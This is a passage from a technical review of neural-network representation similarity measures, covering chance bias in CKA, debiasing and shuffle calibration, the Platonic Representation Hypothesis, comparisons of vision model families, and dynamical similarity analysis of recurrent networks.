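All the trained networks had similarly low error, so the maps cannot show whether the scores follow performance. For a larger contrast, Maheswaranathan and colleagues fed the inputs of the integration task to two groups of vanilla networks, one that had learned the task and one that was untrained. If SVCCA mainly measured what a network has learned to do, two trained networks should score as more alike than a trained and an untrained one.

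Trained networks were not always more similar to each other than to untrained ones. In one example with four networks, a trained and an untrained one for each activation function (tanh and ReLU), the trained tanh network had a higher average canonical correlation with both untrained networks than with the trained ReLU network. In a map of many such networks, trained and untrained ReLU networks were on average more similar to each other than to tanh networks.

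The map fits the idea that the activation function affects the scores more than training does. The example supports a slightly different conclusion, because the untrained ReLU network was closer to the trained tanh network than the trained ReLU network was. A shared activation function cannot explain that. Training appears to have moved the ReLU network away from the tanh network, even though both had learned to produce the same output.

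An untrained network can correlate with a trained one because both receive the same inputs, and the untrained network retains traces of them for a while. For example, a neuron that loses half of its activation at each step and then adds the new number from the chosen stream is a poor integrator, since after ten steps it has lost 99.9% of any number it received. But across many 30-step trials from this task, its final activation would have a correlation of 0.74 with the true running total, because each trial's numbers scatter around their own average, so trials with a high total also tend to end with high numbers. CCA can pick out such a correlation in an untrained network even when there is no sign that the network can do the task.

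Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude from these results that SVCCA and CKA "may be more sensitive to particular modeling choices than to overall task performance". The word "may" is appropriate because the comparison covers only vanilla networks, one task and SVCCA. A reviewer asked whether the effect was similar for other tasks and architectures, but the published paper does not report this comparison for any others.

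The evidence for this warning is weakest for CKA. The researchers showed that CKA groups trained networks much as SVCCA does, but they did not test whether it also places untrained networks closer to trained ones than trained networks are to each other. In Kornblith and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers, CKA scored trained networks as much less similar to untrained networks than to each other. Those classifiers differed from the recurrent networks in task, architecture and depth, so the two results do not contradict each other. But the SVCCA result from one integration task may not hold for CKA, or for SVCCA on a task where the inputs alone reveal less of the answer.

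## The case that the scores can be trusted once chance similarity is removed

Chance may explain part of the rise in CKA that Kornblith and colleagues found in wider networks. Gröger and colleagues argue that a raw score mixes real similarity with chance similarity, and that the amount of chance similarity depends on the width of the layers, the number of inputs and the number of layers compared. If so, the problem is in how researchers estimate similarity, and they can correct for it.

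### The score of two unrelated layers

Suppose that two layers have d neurons each, and that every activation is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1. The layers have nothing in common, so with unlimited inputs their CKA would be zero. With n inputs it is higher. The formula ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖) shows by how much:

1. After centring, the dot product of a neuron in X with a neuron in Y averages zero, but its square averages n − 1. There are d² such pairs, so ‖YᵀX‖² averages d²(n − 1).
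2. XᵀX has d(d − 1) entries of the same kind, one for each pairing of two different neurons. It also has d entries that compare a neuron with itself, and the squares of these average (n − 1)(n + 1).
3. ‖XᵀX‖² therefore averages d(d − 1)(n − 1) + d(n − 1)(n + 1), which simplifies to d(n − 1)(n + d). The same holds for Y.
4. Dividing the first average by the second gives

expected CKA ≈ d / (n + d)

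This is an approximation, because the average of a ratio is not exactly the ratio of the averages. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an older formula that also covers layers of unequal width. For equal widths it gives d/(n + d + 1), which is almost the same.

| Inputs (n) | Neurons per layer (d) | Approximate chance CKA |
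|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 128 | 0.11 |
| 1,024 | 8,192 | 0.89 |
| 200 | 4,096 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 8,192 | 0.98 |

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated the last case in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* and got 0.976, which matches the formula to three decimal places.

The chance score comes from the structure of the Gram matrices. When there are many more neurons than inputs, the random activations for any two inputs are almost at right angles, so the off-diagonal entries are small compared with those on the diagonal. Both matrices then record little more than each input's similarity to itself, so they match. An RBF kernel with too narrow a bandwidth produces the same effect.

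Chance also inflates the score of layers that are related. Suppose each neuron in X has a correlation of 0.5 with a partner in Y and none with the other neurons. The true CKA is 0.25, but the same calculation gives about 0.92 for 1,024 inputs and 8,192 neurons. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, the score in this set-up approaches 1 as the layers grow wider, however weak the shared signal is.

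These figures assume that the variance spreads evenly over all d directions, which it rarely does in a trained layer. For uneven variances, the calculation has the participation ratio in place of d:

γ = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along component i. The ratio equals d if all components have equal variance and approaches 1 if one component has nearly all of it. A layer with 8,192 neurons but a participation ratio of 50 would have a chance CKA of only about 0.05 on 1,024 inputs. The table is therefore closer to a worst case than to an estimate for real networks.

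SVCCA has a different baseline. Gröger and colleagues found in simulations that its chance score hardly changed with width, because they kept a small, fixed number of components. Plain CCA's mean correlation peaked when there were about as many neurons as inputs, and PWCCA approached its maximum from that point on.

### Debiased CKA

If the diagonal causes most of the inflation, the obvious remedy is to leave it out. Song, Smola and colleagues (a different Song from the one behind the CCA simulations) derived an estimator of HSIC in 2012 that does so, and Kornblith and colleagues adopted it in a later version of their paper. Write K̃ and L̃ for the two Gram matrices with zeros on the diagonal, and kᵢ and lᵢ for the sums of their i-th rows. Then

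HSICᵤ(K, L) = [Σᵢⱼ K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ + (Σᵢkᵢ)(Σᵢlᵢ) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2Σᵢkᵢlᵢ / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

The first sum compares the tables cell by cell, and the other two terms account for centring. Debiased CKA replaces HSIC with HSICᵤ throughout the CKA formula.

In the example with four inputs, the cell-by-cell total was 10,000 for X and Y, 200 for X and Z, and 10,001 for each layer with itself. Here the new estimator in effect subtracts about 3,400 from each total, which is the average total if one layer's inputs are shuffled at random. Debiased CKA is still almost 1 for X and Y, but for X and Z it falls from 0.02 to −0.48. A negative value means that the layers agree less than they would if their inputs were paired at random.

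Murphy and colleagues tested the correction on comparisons with the brain, where inputs are scarce. They compared two image classifiers, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with recordings of people looking at photographs of objects. The recordings were functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) for 720 images and magnetoencephalography (MEG) for 1,854. They repeated each comparison with shuffled recordings and with random numbers.

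Ordinary CKA was high even for random numbers. It rose across the layers of both classifiers in the same way for real and shuffled recordings, so without the shuffled control, a researcher could have reported an alignment that had nothing to do with which image the person saw. Correctly paired images and responses scored slightly higher than shuffled ones for fMRI, but no higher for MEG. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled and random data and slightly positive for correctly paired fMRI. It detected no alignment for MEG.

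### When only some neurons are recorded

Sampling few neurons biases the score in the other direction. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that debiased CKA is on average too low when the recorded neurons are a small sample of a larger population. CKA's denominator compares each population with itself, so it includes pairs in which a neuron is paired with itself. These pairs, which are absent from the numerator, make the denominator too large.

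If Q neurons come from each population and both have a participation ratio of γ, the expected score is approximately

true CKA / (1 + (γ − 1)/Q)

For two perfectly aligned populations with γ = 300 and 200 recorded neurons each, the score is 0.40 instead of 1. Chun and colleagues correct this bias by also leaving out the terms that pair a neuron with itself.

The correction from Chun and colleagues suits brain recordings better than artificial networks, where a researcher can read out every neuron in a layer. On artificial data with a shared signal, Gröger and colleagues found that the corrected score stayed near its maximum at every width, far above debiased CKA. Debiased CKA estimates how similar the given neurons would look over all possible inputs, while the corrected score concerns the larger populations those neurons are sampled from.

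Neither removes the bias completely. *Centered Kernel Distance*, from November 2026, contains a proof that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. The same is true of the squared Procrustes distance. The paper's alternative is

CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 HSIC(K, L)

Because this is a sum rather than a ratio, adding unbiased estimates of its terms gives an unbiased estimate of the whole. The variance of the estimate has an upper bound proportional to CKD² × ε + ε², where ε is one over the number of inputs, plus one over the number of neurons in the first network, plus one over the number in the second. With 100 inputs and 100 neurons per network, ε is 0.03. Using a hundred times as many inputs would lower it only to about 0.02, while doubling the inputs and the neurons in each network would lower it to 0.015.

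The error shrinks at a rate that does not depend on how complex the inputs are, so natural images need not require vastly more data than simple patterns. The paper presents the distance only as one whose errors can be calculated, not as a better measure of similarity.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Chance similarity matters most for claims about trends, because larger models are usually wider and deeper too. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim of this kind. It proposes that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a good enough model of either might recover that world.

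Huh and colleagues expect convergence partly because fewer representations work for a model that must do many tasks, which is the contravariance principle again. They also argue that larger models are more likely to find the best representation and have a stronger bias towards simple solutions. For an idealised world, they derive that models that learn which observations tend to occur together converge on a representation where the similarity between two observations measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. This measure is the same for images and text if each observation corresponds to exactly one event in the world. Real captions leave things out, so the derivation holds only approximately at best.

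To test the idea, the researchers gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models. They measured similarity by mutual nearest neighbours, which lists the ten closest items to each item in each model and takes the share that appears in both lists. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to share more neighbours with the vision models. The highest score was only 0.16, meaning that fewer than two neighbours in ten matched on average, and the researchers leave open whether that counts as strong alignment. It is still far above the score expected for unrelated models, which is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of items, or about 0.01 here.

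Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend. They suggest that CKA is too strict, because its score depends on exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. When they restricted CKA to each item's nearest neighbours, the trend became clearer as they reduced the number of neighbours.

### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any of these measures and needs no formula for the bias. It has four steps:

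1. Compute the score s for the two activation matrices.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that each input's activations in one network sit beside those of a random input in the other. Recompute the score, and repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Put the real and shuffled scores in order and find the threshold τ that marks the top 5%.
4. If s is no higher than τ, report zero. Otherwise report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), which keeps a perfect match at 1.

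Shuffling destroys only the correspondence between inputs, so each layer keeps its width and variance. For the layers with a true CKA of 0.25 and a raw score of 0.917, shuffled scores would be close to 0.889. Subtracting this chance score and rescaling so that a perfect match still scores 1 recovers the true value: (0.917 − 0.889)/(1 − 0.889) ≈ 0.25. On artificial data, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA.

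The test can also show that there are too few inputs to tell related layers from unrelated ones. In the four-input example, X and Y score 0.9999, but a third of all possible shufflings score at least as high.

Calibration assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. Frames from one video or sentences from one document break this assumption, so the shuffling must keep such groups together. According to *Centered Kernel Distance*, a shuffled baseline also does not correct the bias from observing only some of the inputs and neurons, though it has helped to reduce overconfident claims.

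### The best of many layer pairs

Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model should match which layer of a vision model. Researchers therefore often compare every pair of layers and report the highest score, as Huh and colleagues did. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 give 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores will be above their average.

Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum chance score over M pairs of layers is at most μ + Cσ√(log M), where μ is the average chance score, σ describes the spread of chance scores and C is a constant. This bound grows slowly with M. Going from 2 layers per model to 128 raises the number of pairs from 4 to 16,384, but √(log M) rises only by a factor of about 2.6. Neighbouring layers also resemble each other, which reduces the effective number of comparisons. Still, deeper models get higher maximum scores by chance,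 regardless of what they learned.

When a comparison reports the highest score across all pairs of layers, the shuffling test has to repeat the whole search. Each round applies the same shuffle to all layers of one model, recomputes all the scores and records the highest. The test then compares the real maximum with these shuffled maxima. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still favours pairs that score high by chance. In simulations with random layers, repeating the search removed the effect of depth, while calibrating the pairs separately did not.

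### Vision and language models after calibration

Gröger and colleagues applied their method to 204 pairs of models, each with one vision model and one language model, using the same kind of image and caption data as Huh and colleagues. The models' widths ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs. If the variance were evenly spread, chance CKA would range from about 0.16 to 0.89 across these widths, which is enough to create a trend even if the models were not converging.

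The researchers correlated each measure with the language models' ranking by capability, before and after calibration:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
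| CKA restricted to 10 nearest neighbours | 0.87 | 0.87 |

SVCCA also lost its apparent trend, while the measures based on neighbours kept theirs. Comparisons between video and language models showed the same contrast. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, since models with the same geometry must also agree on neighbours.

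Calibration removed most of the tendency for CKA to rise with capability, but this does less to undermine Huh and colleagues, whose main evidence was the nearest-neighbour measure. All 204 pairs of vision and language models still scored significantly above chance on CKA as well as on the neighbour measures, so the result does not rule out global similarity between them.

"Most" also depends on the version of CKA. After the same calibration, the correlation is 0.45 for linear CKA, which would still count as a moderate trend, but −0.01 for debiased CKA, although both are meant to estimate the same quantity. The correlation for debiased CKA was 0.65 before calibration, and the drop suggests that correcting for width alone is not enough when the reported score is the best of many layers.

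The further claim that different models give each input similar neighbours, but not similar distances to them, rests partly on RBF CKA with a very narrow bandwidth, which showed no significant alignment for most pairs. At such a bandwidth, both Gram matrices may be nearly diagonal, so the test could miss a real similarity in distances.

### What remains after correction

Tang and colleagues examined the corrected scores in model fingerprinting, which tries to establish whether one language model derives from another, for example because someone copied its weights and modified them. One method, REEF, compares two models' activations on 200 inputs and treats a CKA below 0.5 as a sign that the models are unrelated. On the simulated random data with 200 inputs, debiasing lowered CKA from 0.976 to 0.001.

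Ordinary CKA overstated similarity much less for real models. The researchers compared the original and instruction-tuned versions of seven language models, 14 models in all. Among pairs with no shared origin, ordinary CKA averaged 0.718 and debiased CKA 0.646. The overstatement was therefore about 0.07 rather than almost 1, probably because the activations of trained models concentrate in relatively few directions. For pairs made up of an original model and its own tuned version, debiasing lowered the average from 0.843 to 0.801.

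The corrected scores still failed as fingerprints because the scores of related and unrelated pairs overlapped. The original Qwen3-1.7b scored 0.685 with Qwen2.5-7b, from which it does not derive, and 0.674 with its own tuned version. "Unrelated" here means only that neither model descends from the other, so unrelated models may still have much in common if they come from one developer or were trained on similar text.

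To see how much of the similarity came from training, Tang and colleagues gave the seven original models random weights and compared them again. Debiased CKA averaged 0.46 with random weights and 0.69 with trained weights. Training clearly raised the score, but the models reached two thirds of the trained average without it, even though debiasing had removed the chance similarity. The models had related architectures and, like the untrained recurrent networks, all received the same inputs. Shuffling would not remove the remaining similarity either, because it depends on the correct pairing of inputs.

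*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that the models and their capacity alone are unlikely to explain alignment, because a representation is a product of both the model and the data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, argues that the Platonic hypothesis needs a criterion for what a representation is about, and suggests looking for one in the tasks that the representation serves.

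CKA also remains sensitive to rescaling individual neurons after correction for chance similarity, even when the network's function stays the same. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) rescaled neurons in three image classifiers by random factors between 0 and 2 and adjusted the other weights to compensate. With 25,000 images and at most 2,048 neurons, chance similarity was negligible, and shuffled pairs scored close to zero. Yet debiased CKA between the last hidden layers of the original and altered networks averaged 0.90 to 0.94, depending on the classifier.

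Chance similarity is also unlikely to explain all the groups in Maheswaranathan and colleagues' maps of recurrent networks. Their tanh and ReLU networks came in the same widths, so d/(n + d) is the same for both at any given width and number of inputs. The baselines could still differ if one activation function spreads the variance over more directions. The LSTM's state is also twice as long as the other architectures' states for the same number of neurons. Repeating the maps with shuffled inputs would show how much these differences contribute.

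## Whether grouping by architecture reflects a real difference in computation

The groups that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found in their maps of recurrent networks have two possible explanations. The networks may compute in the same way, in which case SVCCA and CKA are picking up incidental differences in form, such as the range of values a tanh or ReLU neuron can produce. Or the networks' geometry may differ because their computations do. Qian and Pehlevan lean towards the first explanation, but Tolmachev and Engel disagree. Qian and Pehlevan write in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) that networks with different architectures can look distinct but often have the same underlying dynamics.

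If networks in different groups share the same computation, the groups should fade when researchers compare how the networks' states change over time instead of where the states lie. The networks should also perform equally well under unfamiliar conditions, such as noisier inputs or longer trials. If the computations differ, the groups should remain, and some networks should fail where others succeed. Researchers can also compare two networks with the same architecture but different training objectives. If the two are no longer similar, the score cannot depend on architecture alone.

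### Families of vision models

For vision models, there are figures for how well each measure separates the groups. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, compared 35 models that had all learned from the same ImageNet images. They sorted the models into six families by architecture and training method:

- supervised convolutional networks, which learn from labelled images (14 models, from AlexNet to ResNet-152)
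- self-supervised convolutional networks, which learn without labels, for example by giving similar representations to two altered copies of a picture (4 models)
- supervised vision transformers (4 models)
- self-supervised vision transformers (5 models)
- ConvNeXt, a convolutional design that borrows features from transformers (4 models)
- Swin, a transformer that borrows features from convolutional networks (4 models)

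For each measure they calculated d′, this time comparing pairs of models within a family with pairs from different families. They also calculated how often a random pair from the same family scored higher than a random pair from different families, which would be 50% for a measure that could not tell families apart. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, repeated the comparison with more measures, including CKA and SVCCA:

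| Measure | d′ (2025) | Same-family pair scores higher (2025) | d′ (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 93% | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | – | – | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 | 90% | 3.59 |
| Procrustes alignment | 3.03 | 90% | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | 2.02 | 81% | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | – | – | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | – | – | 1.02 |

Soft matching separated the model families better than Procrustes alignment, which separated them better than linear regression. Each method in that order allows freer transformations of one model's activations into another's. The pattern was similar on three other image collections.

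These figures show that CKA is sensitive to a model's architecture and training, but not that the families compute differently, because both studies use separation by family as the criterion for a good measure. In the 2025 study, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this criterion rests on human intuition and that models from different families sometimes converge. Bo and colleagues' behavioural measures hardly separated convolutional networks from transformers, so much of the geometric difference may have little effect on what the models do. But they used other models and broader groups, so the two sets of figures are only loosely comparable.

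### Why SVCCA separated the vision families weakly

Wu and colleagues attribute the low figures for SVCCA and PWCCA to CCA's invariance to linear changes. If every layer in one family resembled X = [10u₁, u₂] from the earlier example, and every layer in another resembled Z = [u₁, 10u₂], plain CCA would give every pair a score of 1, whether within or between families. CKA would give 1 within a family and 0.02 between families. SVCCA behaves like plain CCA on the directions it keeps after truncation, and there may be hundreds of these in a large vision model. A shortage of inputs is unlikely to explain the low figures, since the main comparison used 50,000 images.

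Yet SVCCA clearly grouped the recurrent networks. One reason may be that CCA ignores only linear changes, and in general no linear map turns the responses of tanh neurons into those of ReLU neurons.

The recurrent groups were also more uniform, because all the networks in a group had the same update equations and differed mainly in seed, size and regularisation. The supervised convolutional family, by contrast, includes both AlexNet, with eight layers, and ResNet-152, with 152. Variation within a family lowers d′ even if the families differ on average.

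The tasks may matter too. A supervised ImageNet model has to make 1,000 classes linearly readable from the layer that Wu and colleagues compared, so accurate models probably share many directions. The 3-bit memory task requires only three directions, so a larger fraction of the directions that SVCCA averages can vary with the architecture.

Neither study tests these explanations against each other, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues report no d′ that would allow a direct comparison. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the weak separation reflects shared strategies, limits of the measures or constraints from the task.

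### Training objective

In their later study, Wu and colleagues also combined all seven measures using similarity network fusion. This method builds a graph of the models for each measure, then repeatedly updates each graph using the average of the others, so that links supported by several measures become stronger. The fused scores had a d′ of 12.42. Because the updates pull together models that have neighbours in common, this value does not show that the families are three times as different as they are under CKA.

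The fused scores grouped self-supervised ResNets with self-supervised transformers rather than with supervised ResNets. This is hard to explain if the scores mainly reflect architecture. Wu and colleagues conclude that all self-supervised models form one cluster, but they also report that masked autoencoders, which learn without labels by filling in hidden parts of an image, grouped with the supervised ConvNeXt and Swin models. The clusters of self-supervised models also changed when CIFAR-10 images replaced ImageNet images.

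*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) covers a wider range of models. Its 64 vision models include 30 supervised, 20 self-supervised and 14 image-text models, which learn to match pictures with captions. They range from about 12 million to over 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers computed linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs of models on each of 23 image collections, then correlated the scores between each pair of collections. A high correlation means that model pairs with higher scores on one collection tend to have higher scores on the other.

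The average correlation was 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.12. It was highest among self-supervised models and lowest between image-text and supervised models. The researchers rank the training objective as the most important influence on how stable the scores are from one image collection to another, followed by model size. They report minimal effects of architecture and amount of training data. This ranking does not cover how high the scores are.

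The evidence from the scores themselves is a set of maps on three image collections, in which the models clustered by training objective, with no obvious clusters by architecture or size. But among these models, the objective is closely tied to the training data. None of the image-text models were trained on ImageNet, and only image-text models were trained on the largest collections, which contain billions of images. The maps therefore cannot show how much of the clustering comes from the objective.

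These 64 models do not cluster by architecture, which seems to conflict with the high d′ values that Wu and colleagues found. This is probably because Wu and colleagues' models all learned from the same images, while these learned from very different data, and such large differences can hide smaller ones on a map. In both studies, CKA or a combination that includes it responds to more than architecture. The training objective also appears to affect the scores, and because it defines what a network has to learn, this is some evidence that the scores reflect computation as well as architecture.

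### Architecture, optimiser and random seed

An optimiser is the rule for updating a network's weights based on its errors. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, while Adam also rescales each weight's steps according to the size of its recent gradients. In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer with both optimisers, mostly for 4,000 epochs. They used CKA to compare each layer with itself at different epochs.

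The transformer's layers changed in step, unlike the ResNet's. The networks first learned general patterns, then memorised unusual or mislabelled images, and then kept changing after they had fitted the training data almost perfectly. The boundaries between these three phases were clearer with SGD than with Adam, and clearer in the transformer than in the ResNet. Architecture and optimiser therefore affected how training progressed, but this does not establish how different the finished networks were. Sharon and Dar also compared Adam-trained networks directly with SGD-trained ones, but found it hard to draw significant insights from the charts.

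Two first layers can have a high CKA even if one of them has learned nothing, which limits what CKA can show about early layers. Late in training with Adam, the ResNet's first layer was more similar to its random starting state than to its state when the network had done best on new images. The CKA between the trained and untrained first layer was nearly 1, compared with slightly above 0.8 in Kornblith and colleagues' ten-layer network. The return towards the starting state did not occur with SGD, in narrower ResNets, or when Sharon and Dar effectively switched off Adam's rescaling. Chance similarity may account for part of the high score, because this layer produces 65,536 numbers per image and the comparison used batches of 512 images.

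The best-known early study of the random seed's effect is *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (2020), by Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues. Their image classifiers performed similarly, but the intermediate and later layers differed substantially. The researchers traced this mainly to how the networks arranged images within a category, rather than to where they placed the categories. They recommended studying groups of networks instead of drawing conclusions from a single one.

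In recurrent networks, the effect of the seed seems to depend on the task. Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 vanilla tanh networks on each of three tasks, with ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. On the integration and 3-bit memory tasks, a linear map could predict any network's activity almost perfectly from any other's. By contrast, *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) reports a range of solutions to a modular arithmetic task, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. Only some of the trained networks used phase codes, which represent a number by the timing of an oscillation.

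None of these studies varied objective, architecture, optimiser and seed together, so the evidence does not support a ranking of all four.

### Recurrent networks trained to differ

Another way to find out whether a difference in geometry involves a difference in computation is to force the geometry to change. Qian and Pehlevan first trained an ordinary network as a reference. They then trained a second network on the same task with an extra penalty for resembling the reference:

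total loss = task error + λS

Here S is the share of variance in the reference network's activity explained by a linear regression on the new network's activity, and λ is 0.05. Before computing S, the researchers removed the part of each network's activity that produces the output, because two networks that give the same output must share that part. They trained a third network with penalties for resembling either of the first two.

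In the 3-bit memory task, the reference network had the usual eight stable fixed points at the corners of a cube. The first alternative network had no stable fixed points for the eight output states. The second had a fixed point at each corner, but all were unstable. Both alternatives stored the bits through oscillating activity, with small but noticeable errors in their output. In context-dependent integration, the alternatives also oscillated instead of moving along a line of fixed points. The third task required storing an angle through a delay. The reference network held the angle in a fixed pattern of activity, while the pattern in the first alternative rotated.

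The alternative networks show that Maheswaranathan and colleagues' tasks can be solved with more than one strategy, at least for trials of about 100 steps. This helps to answer the reviewer who suspected that each task had only one. The shared topology is therefore partly a result of how ordinary training works.

The alternatives also behaved differently in unfamiliar conditions. Ordinary networks usually did better in conditions similar to those in training. With very noisy inputs, the second alternative did moderately better on the integration and 3-bit memory tasks. The first alternative clearly did better on the hardest trials of the angle task, which combined strong noise with a long delay, but worse when the delay was short.

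In this experiment, changing the geometry also changed the computation. But Qian and Pehlevan trained only two alternatives per task, and all the networks had the same architecture. The experiment does not show that differences in geometry between ordinary tanh and ReLU networks, which are not trained to differ in geometry, also reflect different computations.

### How noise can hide a shared computation

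Qian and Pehlevan did not use CKA as their penalty because a network can lower its CKA with the reference without changing how it solves the task. It can keep a copy of the reference solution in a few directions and fill the others with strong activity irrelevant to the task. They show this by calculation, not by experiment.

Let the reference X contain k signals, measured on n inputs. The other network, Y, contains the same signals, possibly rotated, plus d neurons of independent noise with variance σ². If the noise is very strong and d is much larger than n, the calculation goes as follows:

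1. The noise overlaps with X slightly by chance, so ‖YᵀX‖² is approximately σ²d‖X‖².
2. The noise dominates Y's comparison with itself, so ‖YᵀY‖ is approximately σ²d√n.
3. Putting these into the formula for linear CKA gives ‖X‖² / (√n × ‖XᵀX‖), which is at most √(k/n).

With three signals and 3,000 inputs, CKA could not exceed about 0.03, although Y contains a perfect copy of everything in X.

Less extreme noise can also lower CKA. Suppose the reference has three signals with a variance of 10 each, and the other network has the same signals plus 125 noise neurons, each with variance σ². With enough inputs to make chance overlaps negligible, CKA is √(300/(300 + 125σ⁴)), which is 0.84 if σ² is 1 and 0.15 if σ² is 10. Plain CCA still gives 1, because all three reference signals have a perfect match. SVCCA does too, as long as its truncation does not remove the signals.

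Qian and Pehlevan state that noise suppresses RSA in the same way, but this does not follow from the formula they derive. Their version of RSA does not centre the distance tables, and its score does not shrink as the number of inputs grows. For three equally strong Gaussian signals, the score levels off at about 0.77.

Two architectures with a low CKA may therefore still share a computation. However, independent noise alone cannot produce a tight group for every architecture, because the noisy networks would also differ from each other. In the example with a noise variance of 10, two such networks would have a CKA of only 0.02. Noise could explain the groups only if the irrelevant activity were similar in networks with the same architecture, which is possible because they all receive the same inputs.

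### Dynamical similarity analysis

Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares how states evolve. If we rearranged the time steps in the same way for two networks, their CKA and SVCCA scores would stay the same, because neither measure uses the order of the rows. DSA depends on the order. As Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025), in *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, describe it, the method has three steps:

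1. Combine each state with a number of earlier states to form a longer list. According to Koopman theory, nonlinear dynamics can become linear when described in enough dimensions, and the added history supplies extra dimensions.
2. Keep the largest components of these lists and fit a matrix A that predicts each one from the one before, zₜ₊₁ ≈ Azₜ.
3. Rotate one network's matrix to match the other's as closely as possible, and measure the remaining difference:

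d(Aₓ, Aᵧ) = min ‖Aₓ − CAᵧC⁻¹‖, over all orthogonal C

Consider four idealised networks with two neurons each, where each neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed factor at every step. The first network holds a running total in one neuron, while the other neuron quickly forgets:

| Network | Factors | DSA distance from the first network | Most of an early input that remains after 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
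| One lasting neuron | 1 and 0.5 | 0 | 100% |
| Same neurons in the opposite order | 0.5 and 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Leaky memory | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.1 | 4% |
| Two lasting neurons | 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 100% |

DSA correctly ignores the order of the neurons. But it places the network with two lasting neurons further from the first network than it places the leaky network, which loses nearly all of its early inputs. The network with two lasting neurons resembles the gated networks from the integration task, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues described as using the same strategy as vanilla networks. DSA would count the extra lasting direction as a difference, so comparing dynamics still requires deciding which differences matter.

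### Tests of dynamical similarity analysis

Behrad and colleagues tested DSA and three faster versions of it on simulated networks with known dynamics. One network had a ring of states, like the circuits that represent which way an animal's head is facing. When they warped the ring without breaking it, the DSA distance hardly changed, while Procrustes distance rose quickly. They then removed neurons to turn the ring into a line, which changes what the network can represent. The distance rose sharply under all versions of DSA, but not under Procrustes. This is good evidence that DSA can distinguish a change in dynamics from a change in shape, at least in simple systems.

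Qian and Pehlevan also applied DSA to their trained networks. On a map for the integration task, the ordinary networks clustered somewhat by the scale of their starting weights, but the alternative networks were much further from these clusters than the clusters were from one another. The alternative networks were therefore unusual by both DSA and their fixed points.

DSA relies on assumptions that may fail in more complex networks. *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) points out that it aligns networks by a linear transformation and assumes that the fitted linear system captures the nonlinear dynamics well. DSA also requires more settings than CKA. Qian and Pehlevan used 8 delays spaced 10 time steps apart, while *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) describes a study with 33 delays spaced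 6 apart. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) used at most 20 delays and rescaled the distances against ten random shuffles of the time order. The recorded sequences in *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) have only six frames, so delays can add little history. Distances from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

The least favourable result comes from Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*. They trained vanilla recurrent networks and state-space models, which update their state by a linear rule, to remember two angles through a delay. DSA was more sensitive to architecture than RSA, but by its scores untrained recurrent networks were most similar to trained state-space models. RSA had a related problem, since it gave a trained recurrent network equal similarity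 to trained and untrained state-space models.

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino propose metric similarity analysis (MSA), which compares how each network stretches or compresses the space around each input. If one network lays its inputs out on a flat sheet and another rolls the sheet up, the two are the same under MSA, because distances along the sheet are unchanged, but different under CKA and Procrustes distance. In the memory task, MSA distinguished the architectures from one another and the trained networks from the untrained ones. It applies less widely than CKA because it requires access to the network's function and a well-described space of inputs.

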